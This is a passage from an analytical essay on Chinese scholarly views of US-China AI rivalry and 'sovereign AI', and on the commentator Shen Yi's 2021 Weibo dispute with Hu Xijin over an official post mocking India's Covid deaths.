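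She describes large American advantages. The United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power, compared with about 14 per cent for China, and its private investment in AI was almost twelve times China's in 2024.

Despite all this, Cai sees three ties between the rivals. The first is economic, because no country can make advanced chips alone. American firms design them, a Dutch company makes the critical lithography machines, Japan supplies materials, factories in Taiwan and South Korea do the most advanced manufacturing, and China is the largest market. The second is shared danger. Fake content, automated cyberattacks and loss of control over AI cross borders, which is why China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. The third is the community of researchers and programmers who work on the same open-source projects and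 can keep talking when governments do not. Cai calls the result "symbiotic rivalry", meaning hard competition inside a system that neither side can risk destroying.

Cai and Shen agree that the United States controls the choke points and uses them, and that technology can make states stronger. They disagree about the importance of actors other than states. In 2020 Shen considered the sovereign state the most important and decisive actor in the world. Cai thinks that technology companies now hold some of the powers of states, and she counts on scientists and programmers to calm governments down.

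Cai's advice that China reduce its dependence by developing its own chips and models weakens her argument that economic ties restrain conflict. If China succeeds, it would have less to lose from a break with the United States. She also cites the theory of "weaponised interdependence", which holds that a country controlling a key point in a network can use it to coerce the others. American chip controls are an example. Economic ties can therefore be used to fight a conflict as well as restrain it, and Cai does not show which effect is stronger.

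The research community looks fragile too. The United States has placed Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University on a national security list, and China has targeted a European university, according to *Fudan targeted as universities become casualties of the tech war* (2026), a notice from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Dylan Loh, a scholar there, expects the "chilling effect" of such lists to matter more than their formal restrictions. Cai concedes that politics can split technical communities, but she expects them to act as a buffer.

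In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, an August 2026 Guancha.cn interview, she says that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, shows that chip restrictions have failed to keep Chinese developers away from the frontier, though Chinese models still trail the best American ones. By then, the ratio of US to Chinese private investment in AI had grown to about 23 to 1, excluding Chinese state money.

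Cai does not accept the popular idea that American pressure is bound to make China stronger. She expects higher costs first and domestic substitutes later, and warns that poor substitutes could make the technology gap permanent. She thinks Washington should most fear a contest over which open models the world adopts, because its controls were designed for a race to build the most capable system. She sees room for cooperation on keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents.

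### "Sovereign AI" as control without ownership

*"主权人工智能"在"全球南方"的兴起及中国的合作应对* (2026), by Zhang Shuyan, a doctoral student at Fudan, and Chen Zhimin of CGAIG, is closer to Shen's subject. Zhang and Chen distinguish "AI sovereignty", a state's legal claim to the right to govern AI on its territory, from "sovereign AI", which is what the state does to put that claim into practice through industrial plans, laws, computing centres and foreign partnerships. They credit Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, with promoting the term "sovereign AI" in February 2024, and say it helped him sell chips.

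The distinction is useful, and it corrects a weakness in Shen's 2016 paper, which often conflated the right to govern with the power to do so. Zhang and Chen also abandon self-sufficiency as a goal. They argue that a state should seek control over the technology it uses but need not own all of it, because data, money, engineers and models constantly cross borders. They call this "open strategic autonomy".

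Much of the rest resembles Shen's work. Zhang and Chen treat sovereign AI as a natural extension of cyber sovereignty, and cite two of his articles, from 2014 and 2015, for the claim that governments came to agree on the state's central role online. (The events they give as causes include a 2017 ransomware attack, which came after both articles.) Like Shen, they describe a world in which rich countries own the infrastructure. They also want the state to make the final decisions on AI safety, drawing on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides in an emergency that ordinary law cannot handle. They argue that AI changes faster than legislators can act and so keeps creating such emergencies. This argument is risky because, if rapid change is enough to justify exceptional powers, a government will never have to give them up.

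The description of China has changed most. Shen put China among the weaker countries in 2016. Zhang and Chen say it still depends on foreign suppliers for the best chips but is now also a world leader in AI that can help poorer countries build their own systems. This is close to the official Chinese position, and they are less critical of Chinese suppliers than of American ones. They describe the storage of data by more than 70 per cent of Nigerian government bodies with Amazon and Microsoft as structural inequality, but call the Indonesian payments company GoTo Financial's move to Alibaba's data centre in Jakarta open strategic autonomy, because the data stay in Indonesia.

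Keeping data at home helps a government enforce its own laws, but it does not give Indonesia control over a service that a Chinese company runs and could withdraw. Open-weight models are a much better example of control without ownership, since a country that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the developer does later.

Zhang and Chen conclude from two case studies, of Brazil and Indonesia, that the strategy has clearly raised both countries' technical level. Their evidence consists mostly of plans, laws and investments, which are not enough to show whether the strategy works. The ranking they give for Brazil, fifteenth in the world for AI research, dates from 2022, two years before the government announced its $4 billion AI plan.

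## Shen Yi as a nationalist commentator

Shen's scholarly articles have few readers. He reaches a much larger public through Weibo (a Chinese microblogging service similar to X), online videos, and Guancha.cn, a news and opinion site in Shanghai. There is no reliable dated count of his followers, but he was clearly prominent by the spring of 2021, when he quarrelled with China's best-known nationalist journalist and Weibo users split into factions supporting each man.

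### The rocket and the funeral pyres

On 1 May 2021, the Weibo account of the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body in charge of courts and law enforcement, posted two photographs side by side. One showed the launch of the Long March 5B rocket that had carried the first module of China's space station into orbit a few days earlier. The other showed a cremation site in India. The caption read "China lighting a fire versus India lighting a fire", and the post included a hashtag about India reporting more than 400,000 new coronavirus cases in a day.

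By then, India's second wave of Covid-19 had added over 10 million cases in four months, and medical care was in acutely short supply. Xi Jinping had just sent condolences to the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and promised help. Vice found that an account run by Chinese police had also mocked India, as the commission's account had, by comparing Indian cremations with China's rapid construction of a makeshift hospital early in the pandemic.

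Shen thought the commission's comparison was "very good". According to China Digital Times, an American site that archives and translates Chinese online debate, he called India a "flirtatious whore" and wrote that it was necessary to show it some temper. He also directed a sexist insult at people who make a display of their compassion, and told them to go to India and burn firewood.

Hu Xijin, then editor-in-chief of the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid owned by the party's main newspaper, disagreed. Few people had done more to popularize combative patriotism. Hu wrote that ordinary Chinese people had no duty to campaign for social justice, but that official accounts should express sympathy for India and keep China on "the moral high ground".

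Shen's supporters called Hu two-faced and a lapdog of foreigners. Hu's supporters called him a true patriot and accused the other side of inhumanity. They quoted a rule from the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, against singing in the lanes when the village is holding a funeral.

The post disappeared within a few days, and Weibo blocked the related hashtags. It is unclear who decided to delete the post, and the commission gave no reason. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Censors Delete Meme Mocking COVID-19 Deaths in India* attributes the deletion to censors, while Vice reported that the government accounts had removed their own posts.

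The quarrel resumed on 5 May over Chen Qingqing, a *Global Times* reporter. She had written on Twitter that the comparison was "completely ridiculous", and on Weibo that the commission had brought the trouble on itself. She also shared a post by another user, who wondered whether her editor, Hu, had changed or the times had. Ten years earlier, the user noted, people had mocked Hu as the country's leading "fifty-center", slang for someone paid to praise the government online, and now many called him evasive or even a traitor.

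Nationalists attacked Chen in large numbers, and some of their comments drew thousands of upvotes. Many were angry that she had criticised a Chinese institution in front of foreigners, on a platform that China blocks. Hu defended her that evening as one of his bravest reporters, who had covered the Hong Kong protests at some personal risk, but he conceded that she was immature and had put her point badly. This gave her critics more to mock, and one replied that Chen was over 30 and that whoever ran the commission's account might be young and immature too. No account of the episode mentions Shen joining the attack.

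### A right to state a position

The news agency UPI quoted a milder defence from Shen, who said China has a right to "state its position on India". China does have that right, and it had real grievances. Chinese and Indian soldiers had died in a border clash in the Himalayas less than a year before, and one Weibo user who kept sharing the picture said they were doing so for the young soldiers killed there.

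But Hu had objected to a party body mocking the dead, not to China criticising India, and Shen did not address that objection in his defence. Posting a photograph of funeral pyres does not express a position on the border or any other dispute between the two governments. China's leader had also expressed sympathy over the epidemic that same week. One Weibo user therefore called Shen's reasoning puzzling, since Hu was the one following the official line.

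Other defenders of the post argued that China needs to be aggressive because Western powers dominate a hostile world. That is a poor reason to insult India, which is not a Western power and which China presumably wants to keep from moving closer to the United States.

Some critics went further than Hu. Cai Xia, a dissident and former professor at the Central Party School, said the government was making fun of people who were suffering. She posted a picture of an Indian plane bringing aid to Wuhan in February 2020, during the city's lockdown. Gao Yu, a veteran Chinese journalist, told Radio Free Asia that the world knew about India's crematoriums because reporters there were free to show them. The Chinese authorities had silenced journalists who tried to do the same in Wuhan.

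Gao's point also counts against the comparison. A picture of one country's triumph beside another's disaster is weak evidence of how the two are governed if only one of them lets the press photograph its disasters. Shen had made a similar but more careful comparison in his July 2020 essay on the pandemic. In that essay he also complained that ordinary users were being stirred into extreme emotion online, but less than a year later he was stirring them up himself.

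His remarks also fit poorly with the defence of sovereign equality in his 2016 paper. They do not strictly contradict it, because sovereign equality is a legal status and does not oblige anyone to be polite. But a Chinese case for sovereignty needs support from large developing countries, and abuse of this kind is a bad way to win that support.

### Populist and establishment nationalists

*Chairman Rabbit vs Hu Xijin*, an August 2022 analysis by What's on Weibo, is the clearest attempt to place Shen among Chinese nationalists. It distinguishes populist nationalists, who act independently and are willing to push the government towards a more hostile foreign policy, from establishment nationalists, who follow the government's decisions. It puts Hu on the establishment side in his 2021 dispute with Shen, which implies that Shen is a populist.

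That description fits Shen's tone and his supporters reasonably well, but not his position. He was a professor and the base's director, and he was defending a post by a party commission that had needed no outside pressure to use harsher language.

Hu is no easier to classify. The 2022 analysis is mainly about a later quarrel, in which Hu was the one who went too far. Before Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan that August, he suggested that China might shoot down American military planes escorting her. A blogger called Chairman Rabbit, the grandson of a senior party leader, accused him of raising expectations that the government did not intend to meet. Hu, who had sounded like the establishment a year earlier, now sounded like a populist. The two labels therefore describe positions in a particular dispute better than they describe the people who take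 them.

What's on Weibo also suggests that such quarrels can help govern public debate by changing its subject. Once Hu and Shen were arguing, the debate shifted from whether it was moral to ridicule a neighbour's tragedy to whether it was wise for an official account to do so.

Hu explicitly excused ordinary people from the duty of sympathy, which supports this reading. One user kept sharing the picture on those terms, as a private citizen and not an official outlet. But the shift was only partial, because Hu's supporters were still quoting Confucian rules about respect for mourners. There is also no evidence that anyone planned it. When two well-known men argue about a narrow question, they draw attention to it whether or not that suits the authorities.

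Fang Kecheng, a communications scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, was more worried by the official posts than by the quarrel. He told Vice that the posts and the support for them showed a government-backed right-wing populism. He called its beliefs "to some extent fascist", but said it was unclear how many people in China shared them. The deletion complicates his argument, since the authorities allowed both the post and its removal. It fits better with the view of Kacie Miura, a political scientist at the University of San Diego. She told the Taipei Times that August that the party relies on nationalism for its legitimacy at home, but that anti-foreign feeling damages the friendly image it wants abroad.

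### The trade in patriotic traffic

Outrage can also be profitable. In a Carnegie China commentary, *The Commercialization of Cyber Nationalism in China*, Wang and Li (2024) describe how independent accounts and the platforms that carry them use patriotic feeling to attract traffic, which brings in revenue. Recommendation algorithms then show people more of what angered them.

Wang and Li wrote after a man stabbed a Japanese schoolboy in Shenzhen in September 2024, the second attack on Japanese children in China within three months. Their examples are videos about Japan, including a conspiracy theory that Hu Youping, a Chinese woman who died protecting Japanese children from an attacker in Suzhou, was a Japanese agent. They mention speculation that such videos influenced the attackers but do not claim to have confirmed it.

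They do not name Shen, and their argument is general. Fang, who did not name Shen either, similarly told the Taipei Times in 2021 that many nationalist accounts gain traffic by joining in attacks on people. It would be unfair to infer from this that Shen comments for money. His earnings from commentary, if he has any, are not public, and he was criticizing American power before Weibo had a large audience. Whatever his motives, the incentive is still relevant to how his posts spread, because a platform that profits from engagement will gain more from an insult to India than from a paper on the root zone.

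The commercial explanation also does not fully account for the 2021 dispute. Wang and Li focus mainly on private accounts and platforms, which the state tolerates. But the original posts came from accounts run by the party and the police, which do not need advertising revenue. Private users, including Shen, applauded the posts.

Famous commentators do not necessarily lead the nationalists who follow them. A study in *Science Advances*, co-authored by Han Zhang of Brown University, used millions of Weibo posts to examine how nationalist messages spread. It found that networks of fans did more than celebrities to fuel nationalism, according to the university's summary, *Hug fans or follow celebrities?* The study is not about Shen, but the attack on Chen seems to fit its finding. Hu, one of the most prominent nationalists in the country, with nearly 25 million Weibo followers by August 2022,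 could not stop the attack. Shen probably did not have much more control over the people who took his side.

### Did Shen speak for the base?

There is no evidence that Shen spoke for the base when he made his remarks about India, or that the remarks came from its research. China Digital Times, UPI and What's on Weibo identify him as a professor at Fudan and do not mention the base.

Readers may not separate Shen's personal commentary from his role as the base's director. In 2022, the blogger Chairman Rabbit complained that people took Hu's personal opinions for official ones because they believed he had a special channel to the authorities, and proposed that Hu put a disclaimer on his posts. A similar worry applies to Shen on a smaller scale. Newspapers and broadcasters present him as the base's director when he discusses internet policy, so someone who knows him from those appearances could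 easily suppose that he also has official backing when he insults a foreign country. Hu's rule that official accounts should show restraint but ordinary people need not doesn't settle which standard applies to a professor who also heads an officially designated base.

No public response to Shen's remarks from Fudan or either of the base's sponsors has come to light. That summer, nationalists attacked Zhang Wenhong, a prominent infectious-disease doctor and Fudan graduate, for suggesting that China would have to learn to live with the virus. They accused him of plagiarism in his 20-year-old thesis, and Fudan said publicly that the accusation was false. A university can ignore a professor's posts more easily than a charge about one of its own degrees, so silence about Shen's remarks need not mean approval.

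Patriotism alone does not protect a commentator from the authorities. Hu stopped posting on 27 July 2024 and was still silent more than a month later, according to Global Voices' *China's top nationalist influencer Hu Xijin silenced for over a month* (2024). Analysts concluded that he was being punished for an opinion piece that departed from the party line. That November, according to China Digital Times, another well-known nationalist, Sima Nan, lost access to his social media accounts after expressing support for Donald Trump in the US presidential election. Wang and Li write that the state tolerates nationalist commentary until it causes division, undermines state media or creates a crisis of public opinion. The quarrel over India, though started by a party commission, arguably did all three.

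Shen kept his directorship and his access to official outlets, whatever officials thought of his part in it. In the July 2026 article that Fudan reposted, he lists public health among the problems no country can escape alone, and warns that gains made at a neighbour's expense harm everyone. Hu's supporters made a similar argument to him in 2021.
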